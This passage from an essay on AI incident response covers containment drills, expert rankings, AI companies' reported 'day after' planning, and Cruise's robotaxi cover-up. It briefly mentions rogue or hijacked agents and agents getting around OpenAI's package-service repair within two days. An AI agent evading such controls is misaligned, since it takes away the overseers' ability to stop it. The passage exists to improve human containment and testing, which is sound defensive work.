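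Experts nonetheless consider this work cost-effective. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, which suggests that participants saw them as inexpensive but not vital. Slightly more than 20 people took part. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, although independent reviewers checked the paper with that conflict in mind.

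Discussing a plan is a good way to find missing names and conflicting authority. If two managers each believe that the other can shut down the model, an hour's discussion will reveal it. Physical and technical failures are harder to find this way, because participants can say "we cancel the passwords" without testing whether they can. Alyeska's managers could have talked through their plan in March 1989 without discovering that their barge's equipment was on shore. An unannounced order to load the barge and leave the harbour would have shown them.

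### Rehearsing the reaction or the response

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that in October 2026 leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn against them after a catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders thought it would come within six to 12 months.

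Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believed regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare. Anthropic declined to comment.

There is a case for this work, because politicians will have to make decisions quickly after a catastrophe, and those who already know how a model can be restricted may choose better measures. But the companies have a financial interest in which measures politicians choose, and meeting with senators does not stop an attack that is under way. Curi's report does not show that the companies neglect containment. OpenAI's reply is too general to show whether they do, because a scenario could be about isolating a rogue agent or about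 answering journalists.

Cruise's experience shows how concern about reputation can crowd out the rest of a response. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). According to the report, news stories on the night of the crash blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and leaders became fixated on correcting them. The chief executive personally chose which seconds of video to show reporters. Koopman notes that the emergency meeting was supposed to be about the cause and the next steps, but was almost exclusively about the media.

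By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. That afternoon engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. The leadership disbanded the emergency team the same day.

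Cruise kept its driverless cars running in California for another three weeks, until the state suspended its permits on 24 October. It later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The fault occurred only in an unusual type of collision, so the danger on any one day was probably small, but Cruise's leaders decided to keep the cars on the road before engineers had finished checking how often it could recur. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of two official reports, and it also lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its workforce.

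Some communication is part of containment. Calling a hospital to have it disconnect a hijacked agent reduces the damage, unlike a statement that the company takes safety seriously. A company that finishes an exercise with only a press release and a list of politicians to call has rehearsed public relations rather than containment. By the end of a containment exercise, staff should have stopped a test agent, locked a copy of the weights and reached the people at risk.

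The two teams should still practise together, because a company's first public account is often wrong. The organiser could give the communications team a false early report, let the technical team discover the truth two hours later, and measure how long the teams take to correct the public statement. Different people should lead the two teams, so that an executive who is editing a statement does not also have to approve a shutdown.

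### What would a convincing test measure?

A good test would measure how long a team takes to detect a simulated attack, decide what to do and act, and how much harm the attack does before the team stops it. Small improvements can matter a great deal when the harm is spreading.

Scoring only speed would be misleading, because a team could get a perfect score by shutting everything down at every alert. The test should include false alarms and count unnecessary shutdowns. It should also check that customers' fallbacks can handle the load, and that the repair stops new versions of the attack as well as the original. OpenAI's first repair of its package service in July 2026 was fast, but agents got around it in less than two days.

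Researchers could test whether rehearsal helps by randomly assigning response teams either to rehearse the plan or only to read it. Some weeks later, each team would face an unexpected incident on a sealed copy of the company's systems, and judges who did not know which teams had rehearsed would score the results. The incident should differ from the rehearsed one so that teams could not do well just by remembering the answer.

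One company would struggle to run this experiment alone. Suppose half of the unrehearsed teams and 80 per cent of the rehearsed ones stop the attack before it does serious damage. Researchers would need about 40 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference. Several AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies could pool their teams, and measuring exact times instead of success or failure would reduce the number of teams needed.

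Until somebody runs such a trial, a company can learn from surprise drills at inconvenient hours. If the first drill takes five hours and the fourth takes one, practice has probably helped, though staff may only have learned how the organiser thinks. The company could test how much of the improvement is real by having an outsider run the next drill, with a new scenario and the incident lead unreachable.
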